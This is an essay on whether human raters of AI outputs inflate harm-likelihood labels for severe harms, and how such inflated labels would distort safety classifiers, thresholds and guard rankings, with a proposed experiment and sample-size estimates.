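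In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan and colleagues (2021) gave 553 practitioners four scenarios from primary care. The practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by a factor of 2 to 10, both before and after seeing test results. This finding led Nixon and colleagues to suggest that doctors include the cost of a missed diagnosis in their answers.

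The suggested effect could plausibly be large enough to explain the overestimates. If a doctor's penalty grows with the square of the gap between the estimate and the actual outcome, and misses are weighted about 12 times as heavily as false alarms, a doctor who believes the chance of disease is 2% would minimize the expected penalty by reporting 20%. Many doctors would probably consider a missed cancer more than 12 times as bad as an unnecessary test. But Nixon and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and Morgan and colleagues call the reasons for the overestimates unclear. Some of the participants in Morgan's study did not seem to think in probabilities at all, so their estimates may reflect little about either what they believed or how bad they considered a miss.

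A study of real hospital patients found the opposite of a severity effect. In *Availability, Wishful Thinking, and Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments for Patients with Suspected Bacteremia*, Poses and Anthony (1991) collected estimates of the probability of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) from the junior doctors who ordered blood cultures for 227 patients. The doctors overestimated the probability for most patients, but they gave lower estimates for those they thought more likely to die if they had bacteremia.

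Poses and Anthony call this wishful thinking. The result fits poorly with the idea that people adjust their estimates to guard against the worse error, because these doctors were uncertain enough to have plenty of room to adjust. A patient with bacteremia had only about a 69% chance of receiving a higher estimate than a patient without it, compared with 50% if the doctors had guessed.

But selection may explain some of it, as it may for the doctors who ordered chest x-rays. If doctors order cultures at a lower chance of infection when patients are frail, the frail patients in the study will have lower estimates on average. Poses and Anthony accounted for several clinical variables and measures of how ill the patients were, but that would not necessarily remove this selection.

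### Close calls

Levy and Hershey tested a different way that values could affect probability estimates. They suspected that people first decide what they want to do and then adjust the probability to justify it, which they call value-induced bias. In two experiments, online volunteers imagined having a serious illness with two possible diagnoses and a treatment that had the same "small probability" of success for both. Some volunteers estimated that probability as a number before they learned their diagnosis, and others afterwards. Only those who already knew their diagnosis could adjust the estimate to suit their decision.

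In the first experiment, everyone learned that they had the more serious disease, for which treatment was meant to be the obvious choice. The researchers expected people who knew this to rate the treatment as more likely to work, but the average estimates were no different.

In the second experiment, everyone had the less serious disease, and treatment was a close call. The link between wanting treatment and thinking it likely to work was stronger among people who made their estimates after learning the diagnosis. Some link may well exist whenever people are asked, but the difference suggests that those who wanted treatment raised their estimates and those who didn't lowered theirs.

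The probability in these experiments was the chance of a cure, so they don't test whether people overestimate harm. If the result carries over to raters, they would shift their harm likelihood labels to fit the decision they were inclined to make, up if they wanted to block an output and down if they wanted to let it through. The labels would spread apart, though their average might hardly change. Severity would affect the labels mainly by changing which decision raters preferred.

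Levy and Hershey's results also suggest that the distortion would be worst for borderline outputs. Raters may need no justification for a very grave and obvious case, so its label would be more trustworthy than that of a case they could decide either way. Labelling teams that deliberately collect uncertain cases, as Ferrao and colleagues did, would then collect those most open to this bias.

### Whether inflation helps the people who use the number

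Liefgreen and colleagues think that forecasters would ideally give calibrated probabilities, unaffected by how severe the outcome would be. People who receive the same warning have different reasons to act, so each can combine the likelihood with the severity and apply their own threshold.

Suppose a severe flood has a 30% chance of happening, but a forecaster's warning makes it sound like 50%. The warning won't change the decision of a farmer who moves livestock at 10% or a shop that closes at 70%, but a school that closes at 40% will now close. That threshold implies that staying open in a flood is 1.5 times as bad as closing needlessly. If closing needlessly counts as a loss of 1, the school's expected loss is 0.7 if it closes and 0.45 if it stays open, so the inflated warning leaves it worse off.

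Inflating a forecast helps only people who would otherwise do too little. If a school should close at a 20% risk but its managers always wait for 40%, reporting the 20% risk as 40% gets them to the right decision. A forecaster who writes one warning for a whole city can't know how many people are in this position.

Liefgreen and colleagues also caution against treating the severity effect as a sign that forecasters are incompetent. They argue that perfect calibration is probably unattainable and that, without it, shading an estimate can be a rational response to uncertainty.

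This is a good defence of a forecaster whose warning effectively decides what people do, but a weaker one of inflating the likelihood itself. If the forecaster thinks that 20% and 40% are equally plausible, the school still needs the average, 30%. The grid already has a column for severity, so moving a severe flood up a likelihood row as well can count its severity twice.

The case for calibrated likelihoods is even stronger for labels that go into a dataset, because the people who set the threshold may not have met the raters and may set different thresholds for different products. They would also have trouble removing the inflation afterwards. The forecaster study shows that likelihoods were higher for severe impacts than for minor ones, but not whether the severe ones were too high or the minor ones too low. The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest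 that the reversal Weber predicted could happen with red warnings, which are expensive and disruptive. A forecaster worried about shutting down a city for nothing might put the worst floods in a lower likelihood row than the evidence supports.

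## Whether the effect reaches people who label AI outputs

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which raters of AI outputs stated the chance of harm while only the severity of the harm changed. The claim that raters blend is therefore an inference from people who judged apples, floods and x-rays. It rests on four premises:

1. Severity raises the probability that people state when a decision depends on their answer.
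2. Harm labelling involves severe outcomes, vague probabilities and a decision that depends on the label.
3. Raters know this.
4. Nothing in their instructions or working conditions cancels the effect.

### From one story to a day of labelling

The laboratory effect is probably real but only about three percentage points, and it is unclear what role the decision plays. If anything, doctors who dreaded missing a case of pneumonia judged pneumonia less likely.

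The orchard studies also differ from labelling because each participant read only one story, about either poison or sour apples, whereas a rater sees grave and mild outputs one after another. The contrast might make a grave output feel more alarming, or it might remind the rater that the evidence is no stronger than it was for the last output, in which case the effect could disappear. The forecasters in Southeast Asia rated severe and minor weather in the same session, so their task was closer to a rater's. Severity raised their likelihood ratings in only three of six national samples.

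### Harm labels without a probability

Some AI outputs combine serious possible harm with very uncertain odds. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated at least one of ChatGPT's replies unsafe in about one in five conversations. When Gemini also had information from the user's earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points.

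A human rater who sees only the output lacks the same facts about the user, so a wide range of probabilities is plausible. The theory predicts the most shading when that range is wide.

Many labelling tasks never ask for a probability. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harm judgments, 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help trafficking children across borders, so the top of the scale represents severe harm rather than certain harm. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 doctors rated chatbot replies about mental health from 1 ("Safe and appropriate") to 10 ("Clearly harmful").

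Answers to questions like these should take severity into account, so giving a more serious harm a higher rating isn't blending. The inference applies only to tasks that ask for a likelihood, and there may be few of those.

### Whether raters picture a user

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints in full a *Guardian* report for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products. One said that raters had no idea how their work was used. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and googling what she was editing.

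Jackson-Artis had the thought that should make a rater inflate an estimate of harm, while the other worker had little reason to inflate one. Google told the newspaper that ratings are one of many aggregated data points and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". A rater who believes that need not fear that one low estimate will hurt somebody.

This objection is unconvincing if a harm's severity raises people's estimates of its likelihood even when nothing depends on those estimates, as it seemed to do with the container of poison and the red counter.

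### Time limits and rulebooks

Rachael Sawyer, who moderated violent and sexual material from Google's Gemini, had ten minutes for each task. Another rater in Bansal's report, who had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, had the time limit cut from 30 minutes to 15. Such time pressure seems to be common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that more than half of those with a time estimate for their tasks felt it was often too short for accurate work.

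People this rushed may not compare a miss with a false alarm at all. But rushing prevents shading only if shading takes deliberate thought, and the perception research Weber cited suggests it may not. If shading is automatic, a rater with ten minutes might shade more than a rater with an hour.

Detailed rules are a better safeguard, because someone who applies a rule such as "flag any dose above the legal maximum" doesn't have to estimate how likely harm is, and so has no estimate to inflate. Human annotators for *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of language models as safety evaluators, received training with a rubric, examples and explanations of what counts as safe.

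Rules don't cover everything, though, and they change. Sawyer said that the rater guidelines once banned racial slurs from Gemini's answers, but later let Gemini repeat a slur that the user had typed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that two popular collections of safety labels, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, come without detailed guidelines for annotators. An instruction to ignore severity may not work either, since many of the forecasters blended severity with likelihood even though their grid had a separate column for severity.

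The argument is fairly weak, even though each of its four premises is reasonable. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%. If raters don't need to know about the decision, only three premises are needed and the chance rises to 51%. These percentages are invented. A small effect seems plausible, but not established, for labels where raters estimate the chance of injury. The argument gives almost no support for an effect on labels that record a policy verdict.

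### Studies that come close

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used separate 1-to-7 scales for the likelihood and severity of harm, but a language model did the rating. Even if people had done it, a correlation between the two scores would not prove that severity had influenced their likelihood judgments, because severe harms might really be more likely in some kinds of conversation.

*GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of chatbots that talk to elderly people, included an online study with 60 participants. In one task, participants rated the severity of different kinds of risk, and in the other they labeled prompts and responses safe or unsafe. They did not rate how likely the harm was in either task.

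### One number for severity

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, measured how raters' scores respond to severity. They assume that every item has a single true severity, V, which each rater perceives in their own way. As an item's perceived severity increases, the rater's chance of giving it a high score rises or stays the same.

Nobody can observe V, so the team used experts' verdicts of safe or unsafe and the scores of raters outside the group under study as substitutes. They first checked whether items that raters scored higher were more often unsafe according to the substitute. If experts considered 40% of the images with a score of 2 unsafe but only 35% of those with a score of 3, that would count against the raters. The team also checked more broadly whether raters could tell unsafe items from safe ones.

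The first dataset contained AI-generated images that people had scored from 0 to 4. When the experts' judgments were the standard, Latinx and East Asian groups were the worst at ordering the images, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as everyone else. When the other raters' judgments were the standard, Black groups did worst on both measures. How responsive a group appears therefore depends partly on whose judgments are used as the standard. In a second dataset of 107,620 online comments, groups who considered religion important were worse at ordering.

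Blending would not show up in this analysis, because V is a single number. Suppose one rater reports the chance of harm alone and another adds 15 points whenever the harm is grave:

| Output | Probability alone | With 15 points for grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mild harm, 10% chance | 10 | 10 |
| Mild harm, 20% chance | 20 | 20 |
| Grave harm, 10% chance | 10 | 25 |
| Grave harm, 20% chance | 20 | 35 |

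If all raters add the 15 points, they rank the outputs the same way, and V can be the blended number. The model then fits perfectly and every rater looks responsive. If only some raters add the points, their rankings differ from the others' and they look less responsive, but so would raters who had different values or misread the question.

Mishra and colleagues note that their measures could handle several dimensions if raters scored each one separately. The measures would then compare likelihood scores with other likelihood scores, and severity scores with other severity scores, but they would not show whether severity had raised the likelihood scores. The team had no reason to check for that, because their raters were scoring harmfulness.

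### Opinions made on the spot

The erratic ratings of the two boron prompts come from *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The same team examined 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to the same exchange with a chatbot. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the person had no real opinion. For example, one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble from whatever considerations come to mind. In one of these, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and 54.

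These scores measured how much people liked an answer, and the sorting depended on the researchers' reading of each case. But ratings of harm were unstable too. The team took three pairs of prompts from Li and colleagues' data, each pair having the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, one person's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Severity could easily sway raters who judge on the spot, since a possible death is likely to come to mind first. But if fear mostly pushed improvised ratings up, the less consistent raters should have given the higher ones.

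Part of that gap may arise because raters who score nearly every prompt close to 100 look consistent as well as strict, though this would explain the result only if they outnumber raters who score everything close to 0. Whatever the cause, dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so a labelling team that filters its raters for consistency may also make its labels stricter.

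### Other reasons for a high rating

People can agree about how dangerous something is and still disagree about what to do about it. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed 16,221 Americans' judgments of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women were slightly more likely than men to want the same comment removed (33% against 30%), and Asian respondents were the most likely of any racial group (39%). But neither group rated the comments as more toxic than their counterparts did.

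A stronger wish to remove a comment did not raise its toxicity rating, which is mild evidence against blending. However, toxicity is not a probability of injury, and these are group averages. To test whether raters are blending or just have different values, a researcher could ask the same people how many users would get hurt and whether to block the output. If raters differ only in their values, only their answers to the second question should differ.

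Li and colleagues also looked for traits that predict high ratings. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal participants gave lower ones. But traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Imminent and physical dangers, such as harm to children, raised the ratings most. Blending would produce that pattern, but so would using a harmfulness scale correctly. The researchers measured participants' values, moral intuitions and empathy, but not their loss aversion.

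Raters also use scales differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark for harms to disabled people, the four annotators' median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). The researchers who recruited the 27 doctors corrected for such differences by subtracting each doctor's average from that doctor's scores. This also removes any inflation that affects all outputs equally, including most of what loss aversion would cause, but it leaves the gap between grave and mild harms.

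Some people spread their answers more widely than others, and subtraction doesn't correct for that. This hardly matters with matched outputs, because if a rater believes that two outputs are equally likely to cause harm, the gap between them is zero however widely the rater spreads answers.

Distress is harder to separate from blending. Sawyer described anxiety and panic attacks from the work, and someone in that state may see danger everywhere. Distress left over from earlier outputs should raise the rating of whatever comes next, even if it is harmless, whereas blending depends on the severity of the output being judged. Presenting outputs in random order would therefore help distinguish the two. If the output being judged causes the distress, then distress is one of the ways severity could raise the rating, rather than a rival explanation.

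Finally, a rater may be answering a different question from the one asked. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each labelled for the safety of the chatbot's replies. For each person, they trained a simple set of rules to predict that person's labels and compared it with rules trained on expert labels. Some people had marked safe replies as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others objected when the chatbot politely changed the subject, which the policy did not clearly cover.

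Like any record of flags, these rules can't show whether raters flagged a conversation because they thought harm was likely or because they thought it would be bad to miss a harmful one. For example, the rules don't show why college-educated raters, as a group, considered a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough to be unsafe, while raters with less education considered it safe.

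Small changes in wording can also affect ratings. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, about 79% of annotators gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning raters different wordings. If severity raises answers to "How likely is harm?" but not to "How many of 1,000 users would get hurt?", the vague wording of the first question is probably the cause.

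### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment should vary only the severity of the harm. The stomach advice and the liver advice would make a poor pair because their base rates differ. Using the same output in two situations would be better. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a double dose of hay fever tablets, which makes some people drowsy. In the mild version, the user is staying at home for the evening. In the grave version, the user is about to drive a bus full of passengers.

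Both versions would state that between 5% and 20% of people who take this dose become drowsy. Raters would estimate how many of 1,000 users who take it would become drowsy. They could copy an exact figure, but a range requires them to make a judgment. The event is the same in both versions, so its base rate is too, and the question is clearly a forecast.

Each rater would judge twenty scenarios of this kind, ten mild and ten grave, and would see only one version of each, assigned at random. Raters should answer with numbers rather than categories. In the data of Ferrao and colleagues, disagreements were usually between neighbouring steps of the four-step scale, and a shift of three percentage points would often be too small to change a label.

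The experimenters would assign raters at random to three groups:

- **Archive:** the labels go into storage and affect nothing.
- **Use:** the labels determine whether a demonstration chatbot blocks the output.
- **Use with a penalty:** the labels have the same use, but raters lose part of a bonus if they overestimate the chance of harm for a grave output.

If raters inflate their answers to guard against a harmful miss, the gap between grave and mild versions should be larger in the Use group than in the Archive group, and the penalty should shrink or reverse that gap. If instead grave outputs attract more attention, the gap should be about the same in all three groups.

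The penalty applies only to grave outputs because a general penalty for false alarms would be hard to interpret. In the earlier example with linear costs, tripling the cost of every false alarm would lower the reports to about 5.1% for the stomach advice and 13.6% for the liver advice, so the gap would shrink only from 10.3 points to 8.5. Making false alarms nine times as costly for the liver advice alone would close the gap, and a heavier penalty would reverse it.

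The experimenters need a correct answer to apply the penalty, so they would choose a figure within each range in advance and use it for both versions. They should also tell raters that a coin toss decided who would face a penalty. Otherwise, raters might take the penalty as a hint that grave harms are rarer than they seem.

Each rater would also choose among bets with equally large gains and losses, which gives an estimate of their loss aversion. Loss aversion should raise all of a rater's labels more than it widens the gap, so the experiment needs a baseline for how each person uses numbers. To provide one, raters would answer a few neutral questions, such as how likely they are to draw a red marble from a jar when nothing depends on the colour. Raters should not expect to hear about their misses, which keeps anticipated regret as low as possible.

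### How many raters it would take

In the largest orchard study, severity had a partial eta squared of .02, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations between two groups. If each rater saw either only mild outputs or only grave ones, an experiment would need about 390 raters in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Testing whether the use of the label matters is much harder, because it means comparing one difference with another. If severity raised labels by 0.29 standard deviations in the Use group and not at all in the Archive group, the number needed in each of the four combinations would be:

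4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.29² ≈ 385

The exact effect size of 0.286 requires 385 people in each of the four groups, or 1,540 in all. The rounded figure gives slightly fewer. Harris's Study 7 had 205 people, which would have given it only about a one-in-six chance of detecting such an interaction, so its failure to find one is not surprising.

Having every rater judge both grave and mild outputs cuts these numbers sharply, by an amount that depends on how much each person's ratings scatter. The figures that Ghafouri and colleagues report for prompts with the same meaning suggest a scatter of roughly 10 to 15 points. Suppose it is 15 points, and that the severity effect varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a guess. If each rater judges ten outputs of each kind, each rater's measured gap then has a standard deviation across raters of √(2 × 15²/10 + 5²), or about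 8.4 points.

| What the experiment should detect | Raters needed if each sees one level of severity | Raters needed if each sees both |
|---|---|---|
| A severity effect of 3 points | 390 | 60 |
| An effect of 3 points in the Use group and none in the Archive group | 1,540 | 250 |
| An effect of 3 points in the Use group and 1.5 in the Archive group | 6,150 | 980 |

The bottom row is the safest to plan for, since severity may well have some effect even when nobody uses the label. It requires about 490 raters in each group, or 1,470 in total with the penalty group. A group of that size could also detect a correlation of about 0.13 between loss aversion and the labels, although errors in measuring loss aversion would hide weaker links.

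If a quarter of participants fail the attention checks, the experimenters would need to recruit about 1,960 people, preferably ones who label AI outputs for a living. The median wage in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity was $15 an hour. Paying everyone for half an hour at that rate would cost about $15,000, before bonuses and recruitment fees.

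## How blended labels change a classifier

Until someone runs that experiment, we won't know whether raters inflate harm likelihood labels, or by how much. If they do inflate them out of caution, a classifier trained on those labels will tend to overestimate the likelihood of harm too, because training fits it to the labels as closely as possible.

### From a label to a score

During training, a classifier takes an output and produces a score *s* between 0 and 1. A loss function measures how far the score is from the rater's label, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the classifier to reduce the average loss over thousands of labels.

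Suppose the labels are yes/no flags, and raters flag a share *f* of the outputs of a certain kind. Under log loss, the usual loss function for flags, the average loss for those outputs is:

−*f* log(*s*) − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *s*)

This is smallest when *s* = *f*, so the classifier learns the probability that a rater flags the output. If raters report numbers and the loss is squared error, it learns the average of those numbers. Neither calculation includes the probability that someone gets hurt.

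When raters only flag outputs, the classifier's score can be far from the probability of harm. Suppose every rater thinks the stomach advice and the liver advice each have a 12% chance of hurting the user, but would flag the stomach advice only at 50% or above and the liver advice at 10% or above. Nobody flags the stomach advice and everybody flags the liver advice, so the classifier learns a score close to 0 for the first and close to 1 for the second. The raters made sensible decisions and the classifier copied them correctly, but anyone who reads the liver advice's score as a probability will think harm is nearly certain, when every rater put it at 12%.

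Majority voting changes the score again. If 70% of raters would flag an output, the majority vote of a three-rater panel will flag it 78% of the time, and a classifier trained on those votes learns a score of 0.78.

Numerical labels avoid these jumps, but a team still has to know which quantity it wants. In an example from outside safety, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) calibrated language models' scores to workers' average ratings, then used the scores to estimate the share of ratings that would be 7 or higher. The estimate was typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating directly to the probability of a rating of 7 or higher cut the overall error to 0.1 points at most. A classifier that predicts the average harm rating well can similarly be poor at predicting how many raters would give a rating above 20%.

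### Calibrated to the labels and wrong about harm

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs like the liver advice will hurt someone. Raters with the earlier Beta(2,18) belief and a cost ratio of 9 report 19% for each output, so the classifier learns to predict 19%. When the team tests it on held-out labels from the same raters, it looks perfectly calibrated because those labels also average 19%. But it predicts 190 injuries when only 100 occur.

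A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern. As the researchers made one group's labels more biased, the predictor stayed calibrated to the biased labels and drifted further from the true labels. The researchers could see the drift only because they had created the true labels.

Some tests would miss the problem even if they used better labels. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) trained models on data with the wrong mix of annotator types. As the mix became more biased, the models' calibration got worse, but their F1 (a common summary of how well a classifier detects the target class) hardly changed. F1 depends only on yes/no predictions, so a model's predicted probability can change a lot without affecting F1, as long as it stays on the same side of the decision threshold.

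A blended test set can penalise a better classifier. If a classifier correctly gave the liver advice a 10% chance of causing harm, the test above would record an error of nine points, and the team might retrain it.

### What averaging removes

Most labelling teams collect several labels per output and average them or take a vote. This works well against errors that differ from rater to rater. Let *b* be the bias that all raters share, σ the spread of their remaining errors, ρ the correlation between two raters' remaining errors, and *k* the number of raters. As *From Fallback to Frontline* shows, the expected squared error of their average is:

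*b*² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*]

Only the last part of the formula shrinks as *k* grows. Suppose the shared bias is 9 points, the spread is 15 points and the remaining errors are uncorrelated. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is then 17.5 points for one rater, 10.2 for ten and 9.1 for a hundred. The first nine extra raters reduce the error substantially, but ninety more mostly make the team more confident in an estimate that is still nine points too high.

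Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, mathematically models a more extreme case. If twelve judges have personal biases that correlate at 0.9, perhaps because they trained together, averaging their judgments reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. Their random noise still falls to 29% of one judge's, so the average looks precise. Nobody has measured how strongly raters' severity effects correlate. The forecasters in Southeast Asia showed an effect in some national samples but not others, which suggests that a mixed pool of raters would have a smaller average bias. But the bias would cancel out only if some raters erred in the other direction.

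High agreement among raters doesn't rule out a shared bias either. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI systems, allows that raters may agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias, and it keeps both explanations open as new judgments arrive.

How much a shared bias matters also depends on how the scores are used. Arbuzov notes that a bias that raises every score by the same amount cannot change who wins a ranking. Loss aversion would be fairly close to such a bias, because it raised the stomach and liver reports by similar amounts in the earlier example. A severity effect changes the order because it raises grave outputs above mild ones.

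### Counting severity twice

Suppose a team wants to review outputs in order of expected harm, highest first. Two outputs each have a 10% chance of causing harm, with severities of 1 and 10. The raters report 0.087 and 0.190, the values the linear model gives for cost ratios of 1 and 9.

| | Mild output | Grave output | Grave divided by mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| True chance of harm | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
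| True expected harm | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reported chance of harm | 0.087 | 0.190 | 2.2 |
| Expected harm from the reports | 0.087 | 1.90 | 22 |

The team correctly multiplies by severity, but the raters have already factored severity into their likelihood ratings. The grave output therefore looks 22 times as bad as the mild one, when it is only 10 times as bad.

In this pair, the grave output should come first anyway. The order goes wrong when the mild harm is much more likely. If a mild output has a 60% chance of causing harm and a grave one has a 5% chance, their expected harms are 0.6 and 0.5, so the mild one should come first. A rater who is unsure about both might report about 60% and 11.4%. The team then calculates expected harms of 0.6 and 1.14 and spends its time on the grave output instead.

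The linear model may overstate the problem. If severity adds only three percentage points, as in the orchard experiments, raters would report 10% and 13%, and the ratio of expected harms would be 13 to 1. A team whose severity scores are rough guesses might never notice an error of that size.

### Applying the cost ratio twice

The same error can occur with a threshold, as in the earlier example of a rater with a Beta(1,19) belief. The designer had already accounted for a cost ratio of 9 by setting the threshold at 0.10, so the rater's cautious report of 0.114 blocked an output with only a 5% chance of causing harm.

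If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, passing an output with a 5% chance of causing harm has an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. Blocking it has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the system more than doubles the expected loss by blocking it.

We can also work out the cost ratio the system is really using. Among beliefs of the form Beta(1,*n*), the report reaches 0.10 when *n* is about 21.9, which gives a mean of 4.4%. The system therefore blocks anything above 4.4%, as if a miss were about 22 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the designer chose a ratio of 9 and the system's settings still show 9. (The match with the 22 in the table is a coincidence.)

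Suppose the company reuses the classifier in a product for pharmacists, who will catch many mistakes themselves. The designer lowers the cost ratio to 4 and raises the threshold to 0.20. An output with a Beta(3,17) belief has a 15% chance of causing harm and should pass. But the raters labelled it with a ratio of 9 in mind and reported about 26%, so the new product blocks it too.

### Whether hidden caution is a fault

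Some people will want all this caution. A company that could be sued over a single death may be happy to block a few hundred harmless answers, and some instructions call for that. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), including one with an instruction to refuse by default whenever the model was unsure. Under a policy in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a chatbot's agreement to help with a harmful request was a violation, even if the reply contained no harmful instructions.

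Blending can also help when a system is crude. Suppose a system uses one threshold, 15%, for all outputs and doesn't record severity. If raters accurately label both pieces of medical advice 10%, both pass. If they instead report 8.7% for the stomach advice and 19% for the liver advice, the system blocks only the liver advice, which may well be what everyone wants. The designer chose 15% without ever seeing the liver advice, but the rater has read it and knows it could destroy someone's liver.

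This protection is a poor safety margin because it weakens as the raters learn more. If their belief narrows to Beta(20,180), the average chance of harm is still 10% and liver failure is just as bad, but they report only 12.8% and the advice passes.

Caution is also much easier to debate and adjust when it is in the threshold than when it is in the labels. Anyone with access to the threshold setting can see it, ask why it is 0.10 and change it the same day. To change caution in the labels, a company has to discover it, then correct the labels or pay for new ones. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, calls the right threshold for moderation "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant". If so, the people responsible for a product should make that judgment openly, but raters who raise their probability estimates out of caution make part of it for them, possibly without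 noticing.

On balance, shading is a fault in a harm likelihood label whenever someone will later apply a threshold to the label or multiply it by severity. It is more defensible in a yes/no label that directly decides what happens to an output, because the rater has to weigh a miss against a false alarm to make that decision. Even then, another team should not reuse the label as evidence of how likely the harm was.

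The same problem affects classifiers whose training labels show no sign of blending. *Regime-Conditional Verification* notes that a safety classifier may learn to flag things that its eventual user allows. A severity effect would be another source of mismatch, and it would be unusually hard to find because no written policy mentions it.

### Putting strictness in the threshold

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how guards trained on yes/no labels perform when the standard changes. Their benchmark sorts prompts and responses into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. A strict platform allows only benign content, a moderate one also allows low-severity content, and a loose one allows everything below high severity. The researchers adjusted the open guards' thresholds for each platform, but performance still varied widely. Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts was 19.2%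 lower under the loose standard than under the strict one.

Their own guard gives a score from 0 to 100, and the threshold sets how strict it is, with suggested values of 20, 40 and 60. It was more robust to changes in strictness. The score measures severity, so a 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm. A language model supplied the training scores, and the team then moved each score into a range that depended on whether the original dataset had labelled the item safe or unsafe. If an anxious rater had labelled a harmless item unsafe, its score would go up, so some of the rater's caution could remain in the scores even though the threshold is meant to control strictness.

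Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, found a different problem with merging two judgments in one label. They relabelled 2,030 memes, replacing a single "hateful" label with separate labels for rude tone and intolerant content. About 6% of the memes were intolerant but civil. For one model trained on the single label, the miss rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 74 percentage points. Training with the separate labels cut the gap to 42 points. Here the merged label was associated with too many misses, so merging judgments doesn't always make a classifier more cautious.

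A threshold is useful only if scores fall on both sides of it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A guard trained to give only a label had smoother scores, which left room to adjust the threshold.

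### One set of scores under different costs

Which model makes the best guard may depend on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of the harmful items and flagged 85% of the harmless ones, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% and flagged 10%.

Hu then combined the two error rates into an average cost per item:

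(1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

In the table below, π is the share of content that is harmful and λ is the cost ratio (not the loss aversion coefficient from earlier). Of the six general-purpose open models in Hu's main comparison, the table includes the three that have the lowest cost in at least one setting. Their costs are calculated from Hu's published error rates. The last two columns are for comparison and use no model.

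| Harmful share | Cost ratio | Qwen2.5-32B | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.53 | 2.75 | 0.51 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A buyer can change the costs and get a new ranking without having raters relabel anything. This is possible only because Hu kept the cost ratio out of the error rates.

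The last two columns make the rankings less impressive. When 5% of content is harmful and both kinds of error count equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest total error of the three models in the table, but flagging nothing would produce less than half as much. When half the content is harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, flagging everything does slightly better than Gemma-2-9B. Hu's benchmarks include many deliberately tricky items, so false alarms may be rarer on ordinary content. A buyer could also adjust each model's threshold to suit these weights, which this comparison doesn't do.

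Hu also tested recalibration. Temperature scaling divides the log odds behind every score by the same number, which makes overconfident scores less extreme. It cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision, because scores stay on the same side of 50%. But decisions would change at a threshold of 10%. For example, Llama-3.1-8B needed a temperature of 9, which raises a score of 1% to about 38%.

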